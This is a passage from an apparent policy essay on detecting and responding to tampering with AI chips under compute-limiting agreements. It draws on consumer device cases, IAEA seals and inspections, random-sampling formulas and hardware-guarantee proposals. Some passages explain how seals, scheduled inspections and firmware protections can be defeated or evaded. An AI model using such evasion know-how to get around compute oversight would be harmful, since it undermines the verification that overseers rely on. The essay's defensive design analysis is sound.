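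Grading responses in this way is harder for a device than for a court, because a sensor can't detect why someone disturbed the mesh. Designers can vary the response with the location of the damage or the strength of the reading, but these are only rough guides to intent.

If small faults and serious breaches have the same consequence, honest staff might also hide accidents. A technician can hardly hide a chip that has stopped working, but could keep quiet about a dropped server or a warning that hadn't yet triggered a response. Someone worried about a false alarm might turn off a sensor before a repair and forget to mention it. Supervisors would then have less information to help them distinguish accidents from attacks.

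A harsher response plausibly makes tamperers more careful, but the evidence is thin. Becker, Stigler and Malik offer theories of enforcement and don't test whether honest workers hide accidents. The closest evidence comes from Sanchirico's account of companies that keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. Lawyers reportedly advise clients to imagine each document on the front page of the *New York Times*. The railroad company Union Pacific, which faced lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence."

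Sanchirico argues that this caution also affects legitimate work, because people who have done nothing wrong take fewer notes and then forget details or make mistakes that others have to correct. The examples suggest that fear of liability can discourage honest organizations from creating evidence. They don't show how common this is, or whether it gets worse when minor and serious faults carry the same penalty. Data-center technicians may also behave differently from companies preparing for a lawsuit.

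Some of Stigler's other suggestions would reduce the problem. He thought heavy penalties were unnecessary for first-time offenders who might have acted almost by accident, and argued that the state should in principle reimburse acquitted people for the cost of their defense. A chip manufacturer could similarly replace a disabled chip if an inspection found an innocent cause. Tamperers would then have a reason to make their damage look accidental, so the offer's effectiveness would depend on how reliably inspections could distinguish tampering from accidents.

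Another option, which Sanchirico credits to the economist Robert Innes, is to charge offenders who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to lose by hiding. In the original model, a tamperer facing a loss of 100 expects to pay about 33 in total. Settling for 32 would be slightly better for the tamperer and would save the 23 otherwise spent on concealment, while hardly changing the deterrent.

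Sanchirico objects that some people are much better at hiding than others. A tamperer who already had equipment that makes concealment ten times cheaper would expect to pay less than 6, and would refuse to settle for 32. An offer low enough to attract that person would be far too generous to everyone else. Honest staff are easier to persuade because they have little to gain from hiding an accident if reporting it leads only to an inspection and a reset, but nobody can offer a reset for a chip that has already destroyed itself.

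## What happened when consumer devices were disabled for tampering

DirecTV, Microsoft and Apple have each disabled large numbers of altered consumer devices. These cases offer a rough test of whether tamperers hide more carefully once a company starts punishing them. DirecTV wrecked the cards that pirates used to watch its channels, while Microsoft left modified game consoles working but barred them from online play. Apple disabled entire phones, often because the owner had paid someone to fix a broken screen or button.

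### DirecTV and the altered access cards

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, scrambled its signal so that only paying customers could watch. Each customer's receiver held an access card with a tiny computer inside, which signaled to the receiver which channels the customer had bought. Anyone who reprogrammed the card could watch everything for free. Pirates altered many of the "H" cards, which came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. They did much of their research in Canada, where DirecTV had no license to operate and selling altered cards wasn't a crime.

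The fullest account of DirecTV's response is The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), though it relies heavily on pirates as sources, and a company spokesman wouldn't confirm any specific operation. DirecTV could reprogram the cards by satellite, and in the 1990s it broadcast a program that searched each card for altered software and damaged what it found. After pirates learned to block the program, the company began sending every card a few bytes of new data at a time and set its receivers to reject cards that lacked the latest batch. Altered cards therefore needed constant updating, much as a chip under offline licensing needs new licenses.

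By November 2000, DirecTV had made 63 of these updates. The data turned out to be pieces of a program, and pirates who studied it predicted that the company could use the program to disable their cards permanently.

DirecTV sent the command on Sunday, January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. Its director of communications, Bob Marsocci, called the operation "by far our most successful effort," according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. A pirate website estimated that 75% to 80% of altered cards had failed. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total. The Register reported thousands of cards, but Keough, in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*, later put the number in the hundreds of thousands. DirecTV aimed the command at altered cards, so paying customers should have lost nothing.

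If the pirates' account is right, they had about two months' warning and most of the cards still failed, possibly because many viewers had bought their cards from dealers and did not know how to protect them.

### Repair, lawsuits and new cards

Pirates responded largely by repairing disabled cards with devices that dealers sold, so the loss was less permanent than it first appeared. Keough reported that an altered card cost $150 to $300 and that fixing one could cost as much again. For someone who could get a repair, the penalty was therefore closer to a fine of a few hundred dollars than to the loss of free television. The January command reportedly didn't affect pirates whose equipment didn't depend on an altered card.

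Pirates had little need to hide from DirecTV's staff. The receivers sent back only billing information, over a phone line, and company spokesman Robert Mercer said there was no way to tell who was using an altered card. Dealers advertised on websites and in classified ads, and set up stands at electronics trade shows. Pirates did have to get past a check that ran on the card itself. Mercer called the January operation "a short-term solution" because the pirates would find a way around it.

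Lawsuits gave viewers a better reason to be discreet. DirecTV and the authorities seized dealers' records, which named customers. One customer, a computer consultant, had paid $249 in March 2001, six weeks after the cards failed, for a device that DirecTV said could revive them. He denied using it for piracy and said he had thrown it away because he couldn't get it to work. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Robson* (Higginbotham, 2005), the appeals court concluded that buying and possessing the equipment wasn't enough evidence that he had intercepted the signal. The court noted that most of the necessary components could be used "in stealth." But it reinstated a separate claim that he had modified or assembled pirate devices.

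DirecTV eventually filed some 25,000 lawsuits, according to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear two of them. In 2004 the company agreed to stop suing people merely for possessing smart-card equipment, according to *DirecTV to Narrow Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2004), a newsletter from EFF, the digital rights group that negotiated the change. Fear of a lawsuit may have led some buyers to hide the evidence, but the court documents mostly describe people who failed to do so.

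In April 2002 the company also began mailing replacement cards to more than 10 million customers, at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars," according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. Executive vice president Dave Baylor expected pirates to attack the new card as soon as they could get one, but thought they would be frustrated. DirecTV Holdings' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2003, shows that the company was still distributing more advanced cards in early 2004 and expected to finish by the middle of that year.

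That December, DirecTV said that nobody had hacked its current cards, in a statement published in Widescreen Review's *Satellite Television Pirate Sentenced To Seven Years By A Federal Judge* (2004). If that was true, making the cards harder to alter probably achieved more than disabling altered ones had. But DirecTV had a commercial interest in making that claim, and it might not have known about a pirate who had succeeded and kept quiet.

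### Microsoft's console bans

On November 11, 2009, Microsoft confirmed that it had barred Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online gaming service, for modifications that let them play pirated games. The consoles still worked offline, so the penalty was much milder than DirecTV's. The ban applied to the console as well as the player's account, according to Kotaku's *Xbox Live Bannings Upwards of 1 Million*, so opening a new account wouldn't have helped.

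The widely repeated figure of one million bans is doubtful. Kotaku took it from InformationWeek, and Game Informer's *Microsoft Banning Up To 1 Million Modded 360s* (2009) gave a range of 600,000 to one million. Microsoft said only that it had banned "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009). The digital rights group EFF noted that Microsoft had rejected the one million figure without offering another. One million would be about 5% of members and 600,000 about 3%, so "a small percentage" could describe either.

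Some of the people banned may not have been pirates. Game Informer warned that using storage devices from other manufacturers could also lead to a ban, which would have affected players who only wanted more space for their games.

Microsoft had warned owners a year earlier that modified consoles would permanently lose access, and it had already done at least one round of bans when the service had about 14 million members. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* reported that unplugging the network cable while playing a copied game didn't prevent a ban. Many people still had modified consoles in 2009. They may have thought Microsoft wouldn't notice, or decided that free games were worth the risk, but the number of bans doesn't show which.

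Microsoft banned modified consoles from Xbox Live just as one of the year's biggest games, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, came out. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009) quotes a law firm's complaint that the company had waited so that it could collect more subscription fees. The timing made the ban more painful, as it had when DirecTV cut off pirates shortly before the Super Bowl. Waiting and then banning many consoles at once may also have made it harder for owners to work out how Microsoft had detected their modifications.

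After the bans, many consoles appeared on resale sites, which EFF took as a sign that the true number of banned consoles was large. Reselling let owners recover some of their money and put it toward another console. It also gave them a reason to hide the ban from the buyer, who might then pay full price for a machine that could no longer play online.

The 2009 bans gave people who modified consoles a reason to make later modifications harder to detect. Microsoft's statements and the news coverage of the bans don't show whether they did. Microsoft's count would also have missed any modification that escaped detection.

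### Apple's Error 53

Error 53 mostly affected iPhone and iPad owners who had no reason to think they had tampered with anything. Some had gone to an independent repairer for a cracked screen or a faulty home button, and the device had worked normally afterward. When they later tried to update or restore its software through a computer, the device checked whether its parts matched Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint sensor. If the check failed, the device stopped working and the computer displayed "Error 53."

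Apple had a real security reason for the check. MacRumors' *Apple Releases Updated Version of iOS 9.2.1 to Fix Devices Bricked* (2016) explains that the company wanted to protect the sensor and the part of the phone that stores fingerprint data. However, the check responded the same way to a malicious replacement part and an ordinary repair. Apple at first defended the error as a security measure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple eats humble pie, apologizes over Error 53 and issues a fix* (2016). When it later apologized, it described the check as a factory test that customers were never supposed to encounter.

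Apple was facing a class-action lawsuit and angry customers when it apologized on February 18, 2016, and released a software update that let owners revive their phones (Cipriani, 2016, *Apple Apologizes, Releases Update to Fix Broken iPhones*). Silicon Republic's *Australian court fines Apple A$9m over ‘Error 53’ controversy* adds that the fingerprint sensor reportedly stayed off, and that some customers said they never recovered their photos and documents. Turning off only the sensor from the start would have been a better response, because owners would have kept a working phone without relying on a part that nobody could trust.

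About 5,000 Australians had experienced the error, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018). Between February 2015 and February 2016, Apple's Australian staff led at least 275 of them to believe that they had no right to a free remedy because someone other than Apple had repaired the phone. This was false under Australian law. On June 18, 2018, the court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million (about US$6.6 million) for misleading customers about their rights, not for disabling their phones.

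The fine works out at about A$1,800 for each affected Australian, but Apple's worldwide sales would have covered it in roughly 15 minutes. Apple also offered the affected customers a replacement, refund or reimbursement. It did so after the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, had told it about the investigation, according to the ACCC's statement *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties*. Apple's Australian subsidiary also promised to improve staff training and audit the warranty information on its website.

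Apple's handling of complaints gave customers a reason to conceal repairs even when they had done nothing wrong. An internal guide directed staff to find out whether the customer had replaced the display. If an unauthorized repairer had done the work, the phone didn't qualify for service, even at the customer's expense. A customer who expected to be refused would have done better not to mention the repair. The judgment doesn't establish how many people tried that, but the incentive matches the concealment model's prediction.

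### How far the evidence goes

The DirecTV case clearly shows that tamperers adapt. They blocked one countermeasure, kept up with dozens of updates, and repaired cards after the January command. The case is much weaker evidence that harsh penalties make tamperers more secretive, because most of what they did was repair and replacement.

The best evidence about secrecy comes from older satellite decoders. In 1993 an American appeals court considered decoders whose seals had broken when someone altered them. It reasoned that owners couldn't have them serviced, sell them or even give them away, in case someone reported the piracy. DirecTV quotes the court's conclusion that the broken seal had "delegated the modules to secrecy." This was a judge's view of how owners would behave rather than a study of what they did. If it is right, even a mark that disables nothing can lead owners to hide tampering.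 The mark wouldn't necessarily reduce tampering, since a satellite industry group estimated in the late 1980s that 350,000 to 400,000 altered decoders were in use, compared with about 400,000 untouched ones.

None of the companies had a comparison group. DirecTV sent the same command to all the altered cards. To measure the effect of severity, it would have needed to destroy some cards, only lock others, and then see which pirates took more care.

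DirecTV had already disabled pirate cards before January 2001. US customs agents had run an undercover website that sold 3,195 pirate cards to dealers and 382 to individuals, and the Department of Justice records that DirecTV disabled all of them in July 1999. Pirates therefore already knew that the company could disable cards and that a seller might be a federal agent. In 2001, SpaceDaily reported frequent raids, court orders against websites and criminal referrals alongside the electronic countermeasures. If pirates became more careful that year, any of these could have been the reason.

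It isn't clear whether piracy fell. A trade publisher told Keough that about 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite service worth $300 million a year. In a 2008 petition, DirecTV put the industry's losses at more than $4 billion in some years, but it was trying to persuade a court that the problem was serious. These estimates differ too much to show a trend.

A larger problem is that successful concealment leaves no record. DirecTV designed its countermeasures by studying cards it had seized, so a card unlike any of those was more likely to survive. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of altered cards survived in January 2001. Their owners might have hidden the alterations especially well, had a different version of the card, or switched off the receiver that night. Whatever the reason, the selection effect makes the surviving cards look like the work of careful pirates.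 The lack of known stealthy modifications is equally poor evidence that nobody made them.

### Why AI chips may turn out differently

AI chips have far fewer owners than satellite receivers or game consoles. This should help a regulator, who could keep a list of lawful buyers and ask each one to account for its chips. DirecTV had more than 10 million customers and couldn't tell which of them were cheating. But when there are few owners, a few cases of successful tampering matter more. DirecTV could stay in business while a quarter of altered cards kept working, but an agreement to limit AI training might fail if the same share of altered chips kept working and they all belonged to one developer.

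A viewer who wanted free television bought a card or a repair device from a dealer, whose advertisements and sales records helped investigators. AI chips are valuable enough that a company with thousands of them could pay its own engineers to find a tampering method and never sell it. Investigators would then have no dealer to raid and few altered chips to study. Concealment is therefore likely to be more common with AI chips than it was with access cards, although the consumer cases can't confirm this.

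State backing would weaken the legal pressure that accompanied DirecTV's countermeasures. Canada gave pirates limited protection by not treating the sale of altered cards as a crime. A government that wanted its developers to escape foreign limits could go much further by paying for their laboratory and refusing to let investigators in. Lawsuits and raids would then have little effect, and preventing tampering would depend almost entirely on the hardware.

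Mistakes would also be harder to correct in accelerators. Apple could revive phones with a software update only because the check hadn't physically damaged them. DirecTV kept its security in a removable card that cost less than $10, so it could replace the whole security system when pirates got too far ahead. Replacing security built into an accelerator would require replacing the accelerator too.

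## Finding tampering afterwards: seals, audits and random inspection

One way to avoid disabling an innocent owner's accelerators is to leave them running after suspected tampering, preserve the evidence and inspect them later. Weingart warned that evidence "will never be found" if nobody looks for it.

Inspections also have to be reasonably frequent. Weingart noted that attackers may not bother to hide the damage if audits are very far apart, or if the stolen information will soon lose its value. They may expect the damage to be found too late to matter.

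### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on this approach for decades. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They can't watch every container all the time, so they seal containers and equipment and check the seals later. If a seal is intact, they can assume nobody has touched what it protects. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

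The traditional seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap that closes over a loop of wire. Each has a number and unique markings, which inspectors record beforehand so they can recognize a counterfeit. At a later visit, they replace the seal, and IAEA staff examine the old one at headquarters. This takes time, so the agency is gradually switching to a seal that inspectors can verify on the spot, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

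Cameras record what happens between visits. Inspectors spend a long time reviewing the images, but the IAEA has now authorized software that substantially reduces this work at seven Canadian facilities. Some equipment also sends data to headquarters, including reports on its own condition, which can reveal a fault or tampering early. In Ukraine, such equipment helped the agency keep track of nuclear material at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching.

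Between July 2024 and June 2025, the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems failed in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. That is impressive reliability, but it is weak evidence of how well the equipment would resist someone trying to fool it.

The IAEA has fairly few inspectors. In 2021, a core group of about 275 covered more than 1,300 sites and verified about 27,900 seals. In 2024, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That is an average of just over two per site.

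### What tests of seals found

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals, which means opening them and resealing or replacing them without anyone noticing. In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) added 198 seals to an earlier study. The team defeated every seal quickly, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Expensive seals weren't reliably better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

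This is strong evidence against relying on a seal alone. But a tamperer at a real site also has to reach the seal without being seen, and Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that a security program doesn't necessarily fail as a whole if someone can defeat one of its seals. The results may also apply less to nuclear inspections, since commercial seals don't meet the IAEA's stricter requirements.

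Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported that his team could defeat every seal it had studied, and predicted that this would always be the case. He still thought seals could detect tampering effectively if people used them carefully and understood the likely attacks. Simple, inexpensive changes could often make a seal much more effective, but Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made them.

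Johnston argued that defeating a seal is mostly about fooling people, even when a machine reads the seal. Security therefore depends heavily on how an organization stores, fits and inspects its seals, and training the inspectors may help more than buying a more expensive seal.

An ordinary seal also has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the tamperer time to remove that evidence. To avoid this problem, Johnston's team designed "anti-evidence" seals, which store information showing that nobody has opened them and erase it as soon as someone does. The tamperer then has no mark to hide and would have to recreate the missing information. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. An AI chip could similarly store a key used only to prove that nobody had opened it. If someone did, the chip would erase the key but keep working.

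Seals also become less secure with age. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, recommend replacing them periodically, because the longer a seal stays in place, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack. An adversary can also exploit a weakness in a seal's design for as long as inspectors keep using that design, and the IAEA had used its metal seal for more than 45 years.

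New seal designs can also show signs of tampering when there has been none. White and colleagues made a seal that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 made for testing, five changed color before the tests began, although nobody had tampered with them. In a later batch, seals with openings for a wire could darken enough within three or four months that an inspector might suspect tampering.

### How many devices to check

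Inspectors can't take apart every accelerator in a large data center, but they can examine a random sample. Suppose that someone has tampered with a fraction *f* of the devices, and that an inspection of a tampered device has a probability *d* of finding the evidence. Each inspection then has a probability *fd* of finding tampering. If inspectors examine *n* devices, the chance that they find at least one case is about:

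1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

If 1% of the devices have been tampered with and inspectors examine 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered device, provided they never miss the evidence. If they miss it half the time, the chance falls to about 78%.

Random inspection is more likely to catch tampering when the tamperer needs to alter a larger share of the fleet. For a given share, the size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million devices as for 100,000. The table assumes a fleet of 100,000 and a sample of 300.

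| Tampered devices | Chance of finding at least one if inspectors never miss the evidence | Chance if they miss it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

An owner who altered 1,000 devices and wanted no more than a 5% chance of discovery would have to hide the tampering so well that inspectors examining an altered device would miss it more than 98% of the time. An owner who altered only one device could leave the damage in plain view and still have a 99.7% chance of escaping detection.

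Random inspection is therefore much better at catching an owner who needs thousands of unlicensed chips than a thief who needs to open only one to copy a model's weights.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary approaches the problem from the other direction. Inspectors start with the amount of nuclear material they want to be able to detect if it goes missing, and calculate the smallest number of containers, *D*, that someone would have to tamper with to remove it. If there are *N* containers and the acceptable chance of missing the theft is β, the number to inspect is:

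*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

An AI inspectorate could base its sample size on the number of accelerators that a prohibited training run would need. If a run needed 1,000 accelerators from a fleet of 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. If it needed only ten, they would have to examine about 25,900, more than a quarter of the fleet. The IAEA often aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. With 1,000 altered accelerators, those targets would require 23, 70 and 230 inspections.

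These calculations depend on some generous assumptions. The 78% figure, for example, assumes that each inspection of a tampered device has an independent 50% chance of detecting the tampering. But the inspectors' equipment might be equally likely to detect a particular kind of tampering every time or never. The chance of finding any tampering would then be only about 48%, and a larger sample could not raise it above 50%. In that case, inspectors would do better to add a different method than to examine more devices.

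False alarms add up in the same way. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of untouched devices, a sample of 300 untouched devices would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to examine suspicious devices more thoroughly before accusing anyone.

### Why inspectors arrive unannounced

An owner who knows when inspectors are coming may be able to repair altered devices or replace them with intact ones. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. But it can carry out some routine inspections without notice.

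Suppose an owner needs altered chips for a 90-day training run and can remove every trace of tampering before a scheduled visit. Scheduled inspections would never catch this owner. If visits were instead random and averaged one every 90 days, the chance of at least one during the run would be about 63%. With an average of one every 30 days, it would be about 95%. Inspectors would still have to pick an altered chip and recognize the tampering. Surprise matters less if the tampering leaves permanent marks, since a scheduled visit could also find those.

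Surprise visits can be more useful if operators submit records before they know whether inspectors are coming, because they can't then change the records to match what the inspectors will see. Operators at some nuclear fuel plants do this by regularly sending details of their material to a secure electronic mailbox. A data center could submit a daily list of the accelerators in each rack.

The IAEA also sometimes inspects several sites at nearly the same time, so that a country can't move material from one site to another and have inspectors count it twice. An owner of altered chips could similarly borrow intact ones from another data center.

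### When inspectors can't get in

The IAEA treats a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, as it does evidence of tampering with its seals or cameras. A refusal can prevent inspectors from ruling out that a country has broken the rules, but it doesn't prove a violation.

This happened in Iran, although war was also a factor. In a January 2026 letter, the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without the required reports and access, it couldn't rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The agency stopped all verification work there in February because of the conflict. By June, inspectors had made one routine visit, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to a statement by the director general of the IAEA (2026).

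A June resolution of the IAEA's Board of Governors noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. The IAEA (2026) considered this a matter of both "proliferation concern" and compliance. The inspectors could report the gap in verification, but they still didn't know what had happened to the uranium.

Refusing inspectors access to AI chips would need its own penalty, such as the loss of a license or future supplies, because the chips would keep running after the refusal.

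### Inspection compared with automatic shutdown

| | Automatic shutdown | Later inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can act within a fraction of a second of detecting tampering | May take weeks or months |
| Undoing a mistake | Possible after a lock, but not after destruction | Usually easy, unless inspectors had to take the device apart |
| Cost of a false alarm | The owner loses the use of the device, or its secrets | The owner faces a closer examination |
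| Covert adversary | Loses the device, but may keep the attempt secret | Risks exposure |
| Overt adversary | Loses the device if the response comes in time | Can ignore the findings or refuse access |

Inspection comes too late to stop the theft of a key or a model's weights, but it may catch unlicensed computing that goes on for months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says tamper evidence is enough to discourage covert adversaries, but not overt ones.

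Like automatic shutdown, inspection gives covert adversaries a reason to hide their tampering. A sensor's design is largely fixed when the device leaves the factory, so a tamperer can practice on identical devices and may need to avoid the sensor only once. To escape inspection, however, the tamperer must leave nothing that inspectors could find on an unknown date, perhaps years later.

Inspectors may also have better equipment by then, or may have learned what to look for from a case elsewhere. The tamperer can't practice against a method that doesn't exist yet. As with a silent log, the tamperer may not know whether the attempt left evidence.

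The delay also benefits the tamperer, who has time to repair the damage. Someone who finishes a prohibited training run before the inspectors arrive may consider it worth the eventual penalty. Inspection is therefore most likely to deter an owner who needs many altered devices for a long time and has a lot to lose from being caught.

### Inspecting AI data centers

Inspection is common in proposals for international AI agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections of suspected violations, and five include tamper-proof cameras. All three are more common than kill switches or licenses for chips.

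According to Ansari, data-center inspections are already possible but take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also cites an audit framework whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators considered that level not yet feasible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would use tamper-proof cameras, among other methods, to check what chips are doing. It cites the more than 23,000 IAEA seals installed at nuclear facilities as a precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could install their own cameras to watch the chips and make sure nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Both sides could also monitor the gates where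 equipment enters and leaves.

Companies would worry about inspectors seeing their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore suggests visiting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with their remote monitoring. It treats full inspections as a long-term goal, since the IAEA didn't have its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

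Inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. As the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, they expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail, because small facilities look much like ordinary buildings. An owner with enough undeclared chips would not need to tamper with the declared ones.

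*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research organization MIRI, gives the most detailed plan for surprise inspections. Monitors on a data center's cables would check how the owner was using the accelerators. Because the owner might add hidden connections to bypass the monitors, each group of eight racks would sit inside a cheap metal enclosure that weakens stray signals, with other equipment to block or detect what gets through. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections would protect the enclosures and monitors.

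The plan assumes a covert adversary. In ordinary computer security, an attacker can fail many times and still win by succeeding once, but here the owner loses if inspectors find a single hidden connection. Inspectors can therefore keep adding imperfect checks until cheating becomes too risky.

MIRI estimates that the protective equipment would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate doesn't include guards and inspectors, who may well cost more than the enclosures.

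The inspections would range from quick external checks, which could cover most of the racks, to opening servers and comparing X-rays of their parts with a known good example. Inspectors could also take a few racks away and dismantle them completely. The owner would then have to guess what a well-equipped laboratory might find with almost unlimited time.

Dismantling ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the sample would still be small. By the formula above, even a perfect examination of ten racks would have only about a 10% chance of finding tampering that affected 1% of the racks in the data center. If it affected 10%, the chance would be about 65%. An owner who altered only a few racks in a large data center would probably escape detection. Inspectors could examine more racks for the same money by dismantling only the cheaper parts where tampering would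 be easy to hide.

MIRI isn't sure whether inspectors or a determined owner would have the advantage in a search for deeply hidden hardware. It is more optimistic overall, but its assessment is based on three weeks of research without a prototype. MIRI expects governments would want to build one and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

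## How proposals for AI chips combine detection and response

Inspectors may arrive weeks after a key has been stolen, too late to protect it, and a chip that disables itself automatically may be reacting to an honest repair. Several proposals for AI chips would therefore combine inspection with automatic responses. The most ambitious would add a second processor to each accelerator and seal the two together. A bill before the US Congress would instead rely mainly on reports and audits.

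### A processor that checks the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let an AI developer prove how it used its accelerators without handing over its code or data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, describes two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against an agreed rule, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from physical tampering.

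Suppose the rule limits the computation used to train one model. The guarantee processor counts the operations and, if the run stays under the limit, signs a certificate that the developer can show to a regulator or a rival. One accelerator's count isn't enough, because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and each one on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore have to exchange information over encrypted links. This exchange also reveals which accelerators are working together.

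All this depends on data that a tamperer can't easily fake. Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, and a tamperer would have to falsify several independent measurements consistently. A stronger option is to put the guarantee processor on the only data path into and out of the accelerator, a position that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. The processor could sit in the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own controllers to some Nvidia systems, so chip makers might not have to redesign the accelerator.

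An interlock can also withhold data. If a developer started a run that broke a rule, the accelerator would stop receiving work until the developer complied, so a mistake would cause only a delay. Permanent disablement could then apply only to physical tampering. An owner who had broken a rule would still risk permanently losing the use of the accelerator by opening the case, a graded penalty of the kind Stigler recommended.

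Rival countries would also need to trust the guarantee processor. Its designers could publish the design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. They could also use three processors from different manufacturers and require two to agree before any action is taken. The rules would change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved an update, giving those parties much the same power as the issuer of an offline license.

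### Evidence for the past, disablement for the future

Petrie and Aarne propose different enclosures for different claims. If a developer claims that its accelerators didn't take part in a prohibited run last year, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, provided nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Inspectors who found opened enclosures would stop trusting the certificates from those devices.

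A promise about how an accelerator will be used over the next year is harder to enforce. The owner could honor it for months, then cut out the guarantee processor and use the accelerator freely. Marks on the casing would prove the breach but wouldn't end it. For this kind of promise, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can get around the checks. It outlines several ways to do this. Manufacturers would have to build some of them into the chip but could add others to existing boards.

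The reasoning holds up fairly well against a covert adversary that needs thousands of altered accelerators, because random inspections would probably find at least one of them. The same inspections would probably miss a thief who had opened only one chip.

An overt adversary has little use for a false certificate. It breaks the seals openly, which shows everyone that the agreement is over, as a verification system is supposed to do. But a tamper-evident enclosure leaves the adversary with all its accelerators working, and disablement could ruin most of them. Suppose a state opens the enclosures of 100,000 accelerators and the response ruins 80% of them. A training run that would have taken 90 days on the whole fleet would then take about 450 days on the remaining 20,000, if the work scales evenly. That would give the other parties more than a year to react, so disablement can be useful even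 if it often fails.

The same state might spend years secretly perfecting a method before openly breaking the agreement. Disablement makes this preparation harder to hide because failed attempts leave dead accelerators that inspectors can ask the owner to account for. In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 lost about 25 accelerators to false triggers in 90 days. An owner who ruined another 50 through practice in the same period would have about three times the expected losses, which should prompt questions. If the owner spread the practice over several years, the losses might pass for ordinary faults.

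How much these proposals help depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to get around. They judge that states can probably still defeat them, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

The cost of opening each additional device matters more than whether a state can defeat one enclosure. At $500 per device, a state could free 100,000 accelerators for $50 million, which is little compared with the value of the hardware. At $20,000 per device, the total would be $2 billion, and the state might do better to buy or build accelerators without enclosures. Both per-device costs are illustrative, and nobody appears to have published a measured cost.

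One of the PUF covers described earlier could both provide evidence of tampering and disable the device, because a device that lost its key could no longer sign certificates or decrypt its firmware, the low-level software it needs to run. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated adversary would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. A tamperer might then put more effort into recruiting an insider than into avoiding damage to the cover.

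### Enclosures that rivals could trust

Agreements between countries would need better tamper protection than most companies buy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers, and that manufacturers cut back on security testing to release new chips before their competitors. Buyers often can't judge how secure the chips are. Physical defenses are particularly difficult because engineers can mathematically verify parts of a chip's logic or software, but have no comparable way to prove that a casing is secure.

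One suggestion is for two rival blocs to build the enclosures for each other's accelerators. Each would then have a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other couldn't open. They could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think that raising the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price wouldn't rule out this kind of duplication.

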